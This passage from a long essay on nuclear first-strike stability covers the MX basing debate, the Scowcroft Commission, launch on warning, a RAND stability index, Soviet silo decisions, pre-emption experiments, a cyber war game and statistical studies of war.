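SALT II forbade adding warheads to existing missile types. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) reports that Soviet designers had considered a version of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads, though they may have dropped the idea because it was impractical.

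### The "window of vulnerability"

The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. By the late 1970s a common American calculation was that 210 of the 1,400 Soviet intercontinental missiles could destroy about 90 per cent of the American ones. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles would provide two for every American silo.

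A Soviet strike on American silos would not have disarmed the United States, which had more than twice as many warheads on submarines as on land. Critics of SALT II argued that a president might still not retaliate. Submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos and bombers took hours to arrive, so he could retaliate quickly only against cities, and the Soviet Union would still have over a thousand missiles with which to destroy American cities in return. Soviet leaders who foresaw his restraint, the critics argued, could demand concessions without firing anything. The critics expected this "window of vulnerability" to open in the early 1980s and close when new American missiles arrived later in the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) noted that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, took the idea seriously and foresaw five to seven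 dangerous years.

The second step was weak because Soviet leaders would have had to explode some 2,000 warheads on American soil, killing millions of people with the fallout, and trust the president to then spare Soviet cities. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the bombers and submarines alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value. In Ellsberg's formula, the Soviet loss from striking first stayed very high unless the president lost his nerve, which better silos could not prevent.

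### Where to put the MX

The Air Force's remedy was the MX, a missile with ten accurate warheads that it wanted to base somewhere safer than a silo. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter decided to hide 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Large vehicles would move each missile among 23 shelters, with dummies in the other 22.

If the 200 missiles stood in known silos, an attacker could use 400 warheads with 200-metre accuracy to destroy about 191 of them, carrying 1,910 warheads. With the missiles hidden among 4,600 shelters, the attacker would have to target every shelter. If each shelter were as strong as a silo, firing one warhead at each would use 4,600 warheads to destroy about 158 missiles, carrying 1,580 warheads.

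This basing depended on hiding which shelters held missiles. If a spy or a new sensor revealed them, the attacker would again need only 400 warheads. The Congressional Research Service (1981) included "preservation of location uncertainty" among the technical terms of the debate. Arms control made the missiles harder to hide, because the Soviet Union had to be able to count them, and the Air Force planned to open the shelters from time to time for inspection by satellite. The Soviet Union could also build enough warheads to match the number of shelters, which would take about nine years at 500 a year. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the 1981 budget, the projected cost of the basing was as much as $20 billion, or over $4 million a shelter.

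In September 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published a study of ways to base the MX missile. It judged five workable: multiple shelters, multiple shelters with a missile defence, small submarines, large aircraft, and launching the missiles from their silos before an attack destroyed them. Each had serious drawbacks, and none was likely to provide many survivable missiles much before the end of the decade, about when the window of vulnerability was supposed to close.

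President Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981. A year later he proposed instead to put 100 missiles in very strong silos only about 550 metres apart, a plan known as "Dense Pack". Its designers expected the first nuclear explosions to destroy or deflect warheads arriving close behind them, which would shield the remaining silos. The surviving missiles could launch once the debris had settled. Critics replied that the Soviet Union might explode all its warheads at the same instant, or keep the missiles pinned in their silos with repeated explosions overhead. Three of the five Joint Chiefs opposed the plan, and Congress refused to pay for it.

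Engineers also studied putting missiles deep inside mountains, where no bomb of the time could reach them. After an attack, the crews would have had to dig their way out, which could take hours or days, and they would have needed a way to receive the order to launch. This might have suited a small reserve. Missiles on roads or railways, like submarines at sea, would have forced an attacker to bomb a whole region, but the MX weighed nearly 90 tonnes and was poorly suited to roads.

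### The Scowcroft Commission

Reagan then appointed a panel under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general. The panel, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), concluded that no single missile with a single kind of basing, which the government had been looking for, would be safe for decades if the bombers and submarines were ignored. As missiles became more accurate, fixed silos might not remain reasonably safe beyond the end of the century. Stronger construction could delay this but not prevent it.

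For the time being, the commission argued, bombers and missiles protected each other. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases much sooner than missiles from Soviet territory could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than 15 minutes before the silos. The president could launch the land-based missiles in that interval, certain that the attack was real. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine launches so that all the missiles arrived together, warning of the first launches would give most of the alert bombers time to take off.

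This argument did more than new silos to close the "window of vulnerability". The commission recommended a small, mobile missile with one warhead, so that each attacking warhead could destroy at most one. But it also recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, which Reagan endorsed on 19 April 1983, according to the Office of the Historian.

A hundred MX missiles in silos would carry 1,000 warheads, most of which an attacker could destroy with 200 of its own. Those 1,000 warheads could also threaten 500 Soviet silos, with two for each. This is close to what Ellsberg had warned against, because the missiles would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first but would make it much more afraid of waiting. The commission replied that a situation in which only the Soviet Union could destroy the other side's silos was very unstable. It also thought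 the Soviet Union would negotiate more seriously if the United States had the MX.

In *The Politics of Saving the MX* (The New Leader), the political scientist Steven Miller called the findings little more than a recipe for acquiring the missile. Kent thought the deployment reduced first-strike stability, although he admired the report as political persuasion and testified in its favour. Zwart (2012) describes how disputes over basing, money and arms control cut the programme from 200 missiles in protected basing to 50 in vulnerable silos. President Bush cancelled the small missile in January 1992, before any entered service.

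The commission also supported Trident II, a submarine missile that entered service in 1990 and was accurate enough to attack some hardened targets. Unlike Polaris, it threatened Soviet missiles, so it was not defensive in Schelling's sense.

### Launching before the warheads arrive

A government can also avoid losing its missiles in their silos by launching them while the enemy's are still in flight, a policy called launch on warning. It is cheap because it uses missiles and sensors the country already has. An attacker who expects it has little reason to target the silos, because they will be empty. "Launch under attack" usually means waiting for firmer evidence, such as confirmation from several kinds of sensor or the first explosions.

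An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites can detect the launch within a minute or two, but officers then have to check the report, find the president and send the order to crews. A president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

Warning systems continued to produce false alarms. In November 1979 a training program ran by accident on American warning computers, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. The following June, a faulty chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

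How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on the political situation as well as the sensors. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and produces one convincing false alarm a year. If leaders put the chance of an attack during a quiet year at one in a thousand, an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If the alarm comes during a crisis, when they already put the chance of an attack that day at 0.5 per cent, the chance that it is real rises to about 65 per cent.

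Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, also warned that launch under attack, a policy meant to make a first strike useless, can create a reason for one. As a crisis gets worse, officers who depend on the policy may doubt that the warning and the decision will come in time. The safest way to carry out the plan is then to fire before the enemy does.

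### An index of first-strike stability

In the late 1980s Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler tried to measure how much either side would gain by striking first. Kent wrote in his RAND memoir that the usual test of deterrence bothered him because it compared a Soviet first strike with continued peace, whereas a frightened leader would compare striking first with being struck first.

They began by letting one side attack the other's weapons in order of profit. Submarines in port came first, then bombers on the ground, then silos, and finally the areas where submarines or bombers in flight might be. They counted the weapons each side would have left and estimated how much damage those would do. For example, 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union did, because American targets were closer together.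 They then gave each side a cost:

C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(other)),

where D is the fraction of a side's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts damage that a government failed to inflict. They gave it a weight of 0.3 on the assumption that governments care more about limiting their own losses. If both sides lose 70 per cent, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79.

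The index compares the cost of going first with the cost of going second, and multiplies the results for the two sides:

index = (C first ÷ C second) for the United States × (C first ÷ C second) for the Soviet Union.

Each fraction is Ellsberg's threshold, F/S, with a slightly different definition of loss. An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first, and 0 means that one side could strike first without suffering any loss.

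Suppose that only the Soviet Union can disarm its opponent. If it strikes first, it loses 20 per cent and the United States 90. If the United States strikes first, it loses 80 per cent and the Soviet Union 85. The Soviet cost is then 0.23 for going first and 0.91 for going second, a ratio of 0.25. For the United States the costs are about 0.85 and 1.14, a ratio of 0.74, and the index is 0.19. Similar invented figures give the other two rows:

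| Situation | American ratio | Soviet ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces would survive an attack | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Only the American force is exposed | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Both forces are exposed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Exposing the American force also gives the United States more reason to strike, since its own ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.74. The table also weakens the case for the MX. The Scowcroft Commission was right that a one-sided ability to destroy silos is unstable, but giving the other side the same ability moves the pair from the second row to the third, while protecting the American force would move the pair to the first.

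Kent and Thaler (1990) applied the index to real forces in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* and called first-strike stability "currently robust". Each side had enough submarines at sea and other protected weapons to make a first strike unattractive, even on an ordinary day. They also found that cutting the number of submarines could reduce stability unless each side kept a larger share of them at sea. Missiles hidden in violation of a treaty could even increase stability, because the other side could not target them.

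Kent and Thaler also found that putting forces on alert early in a crisis improved stability, since submarines that leave port and bombers ready to take off are harder to destroy. But the index measures only each side's threshold for striking, not its estimate of the chance that the other will attack, and submarines leaving port also look like preparations for war. If an alert raises a rival's threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 and its estimate from 0.05 to 0.2, the estimate is still well below the threshold, but the rival has become much more likely to believe a false alarm. Kent preferred forces that were safe every day without an alert.

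The choice of 0.3 is arbitrary, and a single number does not show which side is tempted to strike first. Kent used the index only to compare forces. He left psychological stress, poor information and mistakes about the enemy's intentions to a broader idea of crisis stability, which he did not think anyone could measure. Davis thought these factors mattered most. He wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike, compared them with psychological research, and sorted the reasoning into a diagram. Most of the paths involved "desperation and fatalism rather than calculation". Leaders who think total war has become inevitable may strike for a very small advantage, or for none. Davis nevertheless wanted governments to keep reminding their leaders that even a first strike could not save the country, which is true when the index is high.

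### The Soviet debate over silos

Soviet leaders had faced the problem of exposed missiles earlier than the Americans, and their problem was worse. The SS-11, the most numerous Soviet intercontinental missile of the late 1960s, stood in silos that could withstand only about 30 psi, a tenth as much as the Minuteman silos of 1963. Such a force is useful mainly if it fires first. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes how Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, and other commanders wanted to be able to pre-empt because they feared an American surprise attack and thought retaliation would be almost impossible. Kosygin, the premier, strongly opposed pre-emption and even launching on warning, and forbade officials to discuss it.

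Participants called the ensuing argument the "small civil war". Some wanted to keep the cheap, vulnerable missiles, and others wanted missiles that could survive an attack and be launched in retaliation. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, favoured survivable missiles, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trusted his advice. A Defence Ministry study had found in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. A general who was present recalled that when Brezhnev was asked to push a button, he trembled and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise.

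The supporters of retaliation largely won, and the Soviet government decided to put MIRVed missiles in stronger silos. It chose three overlapping types of missile, mainly to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on construction. Podvig found that the new missiles could launch two and a half to three minutes after a nuclear attack on their silos. Soviet engineers exposed missile parts to underground nuclear tests, found that the electronics were the weak point, and spent much of the early 1980s replacing them. They also built road-mobile and rail-mobile missiles, which began entering service in 1985.

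Silos were hardened much more slowly. By 1979, about a quarter of the 1,398 silos could withstand 1,500 psi. Two-fifths could withstand no more than 150 psi, and that share was the same in 1985.

Retaliation also requires warning, communications and surviving leaders. The Soviet Union completed its first network of warning radars by the end of the 1970s and put warning satellites into full service in 1982. Because of the country's geography, Podvig doubts that it could ever have launched its missiles before the first American warheads arrived. A more realistic plan was to launch while neighbouring silos were being hit, which is one reason to build missiles that could fly through the effects of nearby explosions. Hardening therefore helped the Soviet Union to launch during an attack as well as to wait and retaliate afterwards.

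Brezhnev did not renounce pre-emption until 1980, according to Burr and Savranskaya. Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles and related systems, thought it had remained the real Soviet preference. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that well-informed leaders did not believe Soviet missiles, launch equipment and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Launching under attack was a much less attractive fallback, because it let the United States fire its whole arsenal.

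### How far to trust the witnesses

Hines and two colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, collected Surikov's account and dozens of others from 1989 onwards. Most of the accounts concerned events 10 to 25 years earlier. Some witnesses disliked tape recorders, so many of the records are summaries written from notes. These include Hines's summaries of the conversation with Surikov and of one in December 1990 with General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff.

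Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that the 1972 Soviet plan for using strategic nuclear weapons did not include a surprise attack. His account and Surikov's can both be true despite the apparent contradiction, because a government can rule out an unprovoked attack and still intend to pre-empt if it sees the enemy preparing one. Hines (1995) reconciled the two accounts similarly in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same research. He concluded that the military preferred to strike first but was deeply pessimistic about its ability to do so, and therefore prepared extensively to launch on warning or retaliate.

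The witnesses' disagreement about "Dead Hand", a system that would automatically order a launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leaders were dead or out of contact, is harder to explain. Danilevich said that the military found the idea too dangerous and stopped work on it. Surikov said that he had designed such a system but that the chief of the General Staff rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Korobushin, however, had told Hines that it existed, and several others said the automatic trigger was in place for use in a crisis. Because senior officials disagreed about whether the system existed, their memories of who preferred which strategy also call for some caution.

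The officers also blamed the arms industry for building more weapons than the forces wanted, which excused the officers. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded. Surikov's account is more convincing because he had helped build the systems he criticised and had little to gain from saying they would fail or that his country had planned to strike first.

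### American estimates and Soviet missiles

Podvig used documents as well as recollections. His main source was the archive of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who had worked on the defence industry from 1974. Kataev was also one of the BDM witnesses and helped Hines judge how much weight to give the others, so the two bodies of evidence are not fully independent. But figures for accuracy and silo strength that were recorded for official use at the time are less likely than interviews to be distorted by hindsight.

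| | American estimates | Soviet documents |
|---|---|---|
| CEP of the first MIRVed missiles | 400–470 m | 650–700 m |
| CEP of the improved missiles, in service from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Strength of the best silos | 5,000 psi, and even 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 psi |
| Land-based warheads in the 1980s | about 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles for two main reasons. In 1976 a panel of outside critics known as Team B pressed the intelligence agencies to assume better Soviet guidance. The next year the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles, and analysts apparently mistook them for the much more accurate generation they had expected to appear in the early 1980s. In 1985 American intelligence raised its estimate of the miss distance for one of these missiles, the SS-19, from about 220 to 390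 metres.

The difference greatly changes how many silos the kill formula predicts would be destroyed. Suppose the Soviet Union aimed two warheads, each with a lethal radius of 300 metres, at each of 1,000 silos, and 15 per cent of the warheads failed. With a CEP of 250 metres, the attack would destroy about 785 silos, in line with the 1981 American estimate of 75 to 80 per cent. With a CEP of 400 metres, it would destroy about 475, and more than 500 missiles would survive.

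Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that Americans attributed to it in 1981. He also writes that it could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force. These claims are hard to reconcile if the American estimate for 1981 was that the Soviet Union could destroy at least 75 per cent of that force. The window of vulnerability did not exist when people were worrying about it, but a similar vulnerability may have been developing as the Cold War ended.

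Documents about missile performance are weaker evidence of intentions. Better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles, and a government planning a first strike would also want to protect the missiles it held back. The best evidence against such a plan is that in 1980, after two years of test flights, the Soviet Union shelved a warhead that could steer itself to its target by radar. This warhead would have threatened American silos far more seriously, and a later version never entered service.

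By Podvig's figures, about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979, about 40 per cent fewer than American intelligence thought. The number then fell as the United States introduced more accurate missiles with more powerful warheads. Almost all the BDM witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first, and satellite photographs had reinforced this belief. Soviet analysts thought American silos were poorly protected and too close to each other and to their control centres, and concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike. American analysts drew the same conclusion about the Soviet Union from its large missiles and from silos they thought were very strong.

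The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed on 31 July 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers and halved the Soviet force of 308 SS-18s. Its preamble described strategic stability as a shared interest, but *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each side used its own version of stability to advance its aims in the talks. The American position on mobile missiles fits this view. From 1985 the United States proposed banning them, even though the Scowcroft Commission had wanted to keep mobile basing available for the small missile it recommended, and Kent's calculations showed that a ban would make a first strike more attractive. The Soviet Union was then deploying mobile missiles and the United States had none. The United States later dropped the proposal, and the treaty allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on mobile launchers.

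## Tests of the theory in laboratories, war games and statistics, 1991–2026

Soviet and American records show what officials feared, but researchers cannot rerun 1961 with better-protected missiles to see whether officials would have been less afraid. In a laboratory, they can instead give two people the means to disarm each other and then change one rule at a time. War games allow more complex crises and more experienced players, but can be repeated only a few times. Statistical studies cover real wars, but researchers cannot control the conditions.

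### Paying to disarm a stranger

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi's *Preemptive strike* (2013) turned Schelling's meeting between a householder and a burglar into a game for money. Two students in separate compartments each received 1,500 yen, and either could press a button within 60 seconds. If neither pressed, both kept everything. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and the chance to retaliate. Nobody could earn money by attacking, so the only selfish reason to attack was the belief that the other player was about to.

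Almost half of the students attacked when both members of a pair had a working button. When only one had a working button, one student out of 26 used it. A spiteful player could have finished 900 yen ahead of the other by attacking in either version, so fear explains nearly all of the attacks. Almost everyone who pressed the button did so within the first second.

Ellsberg's threshold needs a small change here, because a player who decides to attack may be the slower of the two. Let C be the cost of attacking, L the loss from being attacked, and p the chance that the other player tries to attack. If both try, each wins the race half the time, and the average cost is (C + L)/2. Attacking therefore costs (1 − p)C + p(C + L)/2 and waiting costs pL, so attacking is cheaper when

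p > 2C/(C + L).

With the stakes used in 2013, a student had reason to attack if they put the chance of being attacked above 0.18. Almost half of the students attacked, so those who feared an attack had judged their opponents correctly.

Later experiments in Japan used smaller losses, which, like hardening, raise the threshold for striking first. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues gave each player 500 yen, and an attack destroyed 400 of it. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a version in which 176 students at Hokkaido University each had 1,000 yen and could lose 500.

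| Experiment, one player against one | Cost of attacking (yen) | Loss if attacked (yen) | Threshold | Players who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.18 | almost half |
| 2017 | 100 | 500 | 0.33 | 19% |
| 2016 | 100 | 400 | 0.40 | about 40% |

If the threshold governed behaviour, the 2016 players should have attacked least, but they attacked twice as often as the 2017 players, possibly because they had five minutes to think beforehand. The rate also varied between experiments that used the same game, with only about 30 per cent of players attacking in another of the 2013 experiments. None of these studies varied the loss among its own players, so they are good evidence that fear causes attacks but show little about how many attacks a given amount of protection would prevent.

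Governments decide in groups, and Schelling had suspected that a voting council could make fear worse. Mifune and colleagues compared individuals with groups of three in an experiment on 399 students. They expected more attacks on groups, because people tend to think groups are aggressive. Judging by their test statistics, 42 per cent of individuals attacked another individual and 34 per cent attacked a group, while 44 per cent of groups attacked another group and 72 per cent attacked an individual. Groups may have felt more exposed when facing an individual because their members had 1,200 yen to lose between them and the individual had only 400. Or they may have wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would be frightened enough to attack them.

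Hostility towards outsiders did not affect the rate of attack in the 2017 experiment. The experimenters divided students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and 19.3 per cent attacked, whether the opponent came from their own group or the other one. Thirty per cent of men attacked, compared with 5 per cent of women.

### Weapons that cancel each other

Players in a single-round game cannot build trust or arm themselves. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players accumulate earnings over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all past earnings and most future ones, and could never strike back. The researchers used four treatments to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, which led up to 80 per cent of players to strike.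 Players who came to trust each other struck much less.

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to this game. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. A strike cost A$1.50. It ruined only the opponent if the striker had more rockets, both players if they had the same number, and only the striker if he had fewer. A ruined player lost all past earnings and 90 per cent of future ones.

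| Treatment | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% |
| Rockets hidden from the other player | 29 | 10% |
| Visible rockets, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| The same half-rocket lead, with a chance to trade | 26 | 27% |

Equal numbers of rockets come closest to a world of hardened forces, because a first strike then ruins the attacker. When players could see each other's rockets, nobody struck at equal numbers. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, so they stayed equal and neither struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player fell behind at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually as soon as the gap opened. The players chose whether to keep up, so some of this difference may be due to temperament. Staying equal was also expensive, costing each player A$12 in the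 12 pairs that did so.

A rocket is a poor model of a silo, however, because it protects its owner only through its ability to attack. Each purchase therefore also frightens the other player. Ellsberg had recommended protection that adds little to a state's ability to strike first, and the game offered no such option. A treatment that let players buy shelters as well as rockets would test the theory much more directly.

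Hiding the rockets worked better than showing them. In 16 of the 29 pairs, one player had an advantage at some point without knowing it, and none of those pairs had a strike. Three strikes occurred in other pairs, all when both players had equal numbers of rockets, and one was a mistake in the first round. Submarines similarly protect missiles by leaving an attacker unsure whether a strike would succeed, but they hide the missiles' location, while the players hid how many rockets they had. Players spent an average of A$7.60 each when rockets were hidden, compared with A$7.22 when they were visible.

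The half-rocket lead shows why a narrow advantage can be more dangerous than a wide one. Fifteen of the 21 strikes in that treatment came when the players were only half a rocket apart, so that one purchase could have reversed their positions. Of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, seven had kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player with a secure lead could safely wait. Trade also helped keep the peace, because destroying the opponent meant giving up the gains from it. Each round the players could exchange their lottery winnings for agreed shares of A$7, which was always more than the two winnings combined.

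None of these games lets a player who has been struck decide whether to retaliate. If both players have the same number of rockets, the rules automatically ruin the one who strikes. The experiments therefore don't test whether a president would use the weapons that survived, which was the question behind the "window of vulnerability".

### Fighting before the other side grows

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, separated preventive attack from pre-emption by removing the fear of being attacked. A rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and only the declining player could start a fight. If there was no fight, they divided another 10 tokens in a second stage. A fight in either stage was for all 20 tokens and cost each side 5. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second.

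Fighting in the first stage was worth an average of 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage and had no reason to offer much in the second, when the declining player would be too weak to gain much by fighting. Promises were not binding, so the declining player should have fought every time. If the first-stage chance of winning was 70 per cent, fighting was worth 9 tokens, and an offer of 9 should have prevented it. A binding promise about the second stage should also have prevented fighting.

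The players were 230 students at Nanjing Audit University in China, and each played 20 rounds. Declining players started a preventive war in 56.6 per cent of rounds in the version where the theory predicts that war is unavoidable. They did so in 41.0 per cent of rounds when the power shift was smaller and in 44.3 per cent when promises were binding. The theory predicts both decreases, but expects them to be far larger. Many of the wars followed low offers, yet in the version with the smaller shift, even players who were offered all 10 tokens fought a quarter of the time, although they could expect only 9 tokens from fighting.

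In further sessions with 40 students, fighting cost 9 tokens instead of 5, so an immediate fight was worth only 7 tokens to the declining player. Preventive wars almost disappeared when the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. The higher cost is the game's closest equivalent to a rival that can retaliate after an attack. But the students faced it from the start, whereas a state still building its protected force can be attacked for several years with little harm to the attacker. Letting players chat before each round, or keeping the same pairs together, also reduced the number of wars.

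### What students can show about governments

Experiments with students playing for the price of a meal can show that fear is enough to cause an attack between people who have no quarrel and nothing to gain. Some critics of Schelling had doubted that his circle of suspicion could start a conflict without an underlying political dispute. The experiments also allow causal claims that archives do not. Because chance decided which students had an armed opponent, the gap between almost half and one in 26 is hard to explain by anything other than whether the opponent was armed.

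The rates themselves are no guide to how often governments would strike. Pressing the button in Hokkaido took a second, killed nobody and cost at most about a dollar, and the victim never learned who had done it. Leaders have to give orders through other people, answer to allies and voters, and live with the deaths they cause. Israel's government held back in 1973 for reasons that no version of the game includes. These differences probably make students readier to attack than leaders. But leaders in a nuclear crisis would also be exhausted, short of time and afraid for their families, which could make them readier to attack.

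### A war game with exposed command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game with more experienced players. It involved 580 people in 115 teams at eleven locations, including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Argentina and Norway. More than half described themselves as senior professionals, and 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In one scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region of that state and announced that it now ruled the region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

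The researchers varied whether nuclear command systems were exposed to cyberattack. Some teams learned that the neighbour had a way into their system that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Others had the same kind of access to the neighbour's system. For the remaining teams, either both sides had this access or neither did.

| Whose command system was exposed | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Nuclear use, severe crisis |
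|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 0% |
| The team's own | 28% | 0% |
| The neighbour's | 41% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 11% |

Teams with a vulnerable command system did not strike first unless they also had a weapon against the other side's. When only their own system was exposed, 60 per cent of players in the milder crisis and 48 per cent in the severe one said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work at all.

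Schneider and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that vulnerability leads to pre-emption, and it counts against the simple version of that idea. But the result fits Ellsberg's formula better than it seems to. A team that could lose its own weapons but could not disable the neighbour's had little to gain from going first, since the neighbour would retaliate in full, so F stayed close to S and the threshold stayed high. In the formula, the temptation to strike first comes from the other side's vulnerability, and every team that used nuclear weapons had a way to exploit that vulnerability.

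The formula predicts less well when both sides are exposed. Teams in that position had both fear and opportunity, so they should have been the most likely to use nuclear weapons, but they did so about half as often as teams with only the opportunity. Fewer than ten teams used them in total, so this difference could easily be chance. None of the vulnerable teams struck, but only about 20 of them played the severe crisis, so a true rate of up to about 14 per cent would still be compatible with that result.

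Players trusted their own cyber weapon much more than they feared the neighbour's, although the briefing described both in almost the same words. In the severe crisis, the weapon was used by 82 per cent of teams that had it and no weakness of their own, and by 92 per cent of teams that had both. About 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 19 of those combined the cyberattack with air strikes or other conventional attacks. Many saw a cyberattack as a quiet, less escalatory choice, but a neighbour that suddenly could not command its nuclear weapons might not have seen it that way.

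Exposure also led several vulnerable teams to give lower commanders authority to launch, or to plan automated retaliation, so that a cyberattack could not disarm them. These plans recall the Soviet arguments over Dead Hand. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system alone. This made a first strike less attractive to its enemy, but it also meant that a computer intrusion, or a false report of one, could start a nuclear war. In Schelling's warning model, a frightened government likewise accepts a greater risk of launching by mistake.

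The teams had no live opponent and did not face the consequences of their plans. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, reasoning that if players ignored even that one, weaker ones would hardly matter. A real command system would be this fragile only if it were highly centralised, with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later article, builds on that point to argue for networks with many small hubs and several routes between them. Such networks cost more and are less efficient, but an attacker can't be confident of shutting them down. If the same network also serves conventional forces, however, its complexity may make accidental nuclear use more likely.

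### Counting wars

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War. If Kurtulus is right about the Six-Day War, only two were pre-emptive. Fear of an imminent attack therefore seems to start few wars by itself. But a list of wars omits any case in which governments noticed the danger and avoided war by protecting their weapons or backing out of a crisis.

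Preventive motives look more common, though the evidence is weaker. Graham Allison's count, which Abbink and colleagues cite in their preventive-war study, has 16 cases of a rising power challenging a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. With so few cases over several centuries, the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen, and a war between such powers may have begun for reasons other than the declining power's fear of the future.

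Statistical tests of offence-defence theory have produced conflicting results. Karen Ruth Adams found in 2003 that great powers had attacked each other more often in periods when attack had the advantage, and least often in the nuclear age. Two years later Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney found little support for the theory. Both results depend on how the researchers coded the balance between attack and defence, and scholars did not agree on that balance, as Levy had complained. A data set may contain thousands of country-years, but if the balance changes for everyone at once and only a few times in two centuries, it effectively contains only a handful of observations. The period since 1945 also differs from earlier ones in many ways besides its weapons, so weapons may not explain why attacks were least frequent then.

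No two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers study lesser conflicts between them. Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that two states with nuclear weapons were much less likely to fight a war with each other. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller pointed out in 2015 that this line of work implied that war between two such states was about 2.7 million times less likely. Using methods they considered better, they found no significant effect. Estimates become this extreme when the outcome is very rare. Whether two nuclear states have ever fought a war depends largely on whether the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 counts as one, and scholars disagree about that.

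Research on nuclear superiority has mostly examined who prevails in a crisis, not who is tempted to strike first. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig found that the state with more warheads was more likely to prevail. That same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 threats meant to force another state to act and found that nuclear weapons gave no clear advantage. Kroenig's 52 pairs of opponents came from 20 crises, so many were not independent. Warhead totals are also a poor measure of first-strike incentives, which depend on how many weapons each government expected to survive an attack. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated these numbers for a few years of one rivalry, but historians have nothing comparable for most of the other crises.

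## Sensors, AI and the survival of nuclear forces, 2006–2026

In "The End of MAD?" (2006), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's post-Cold War nuclear force, which had decayed badly. By their count, Russian missile submarines made about 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year by the time they wrote, so for much of the time all of them were in port. They concluded that the United States might soon be able to destroy the whole Russian arsenal in one attack.

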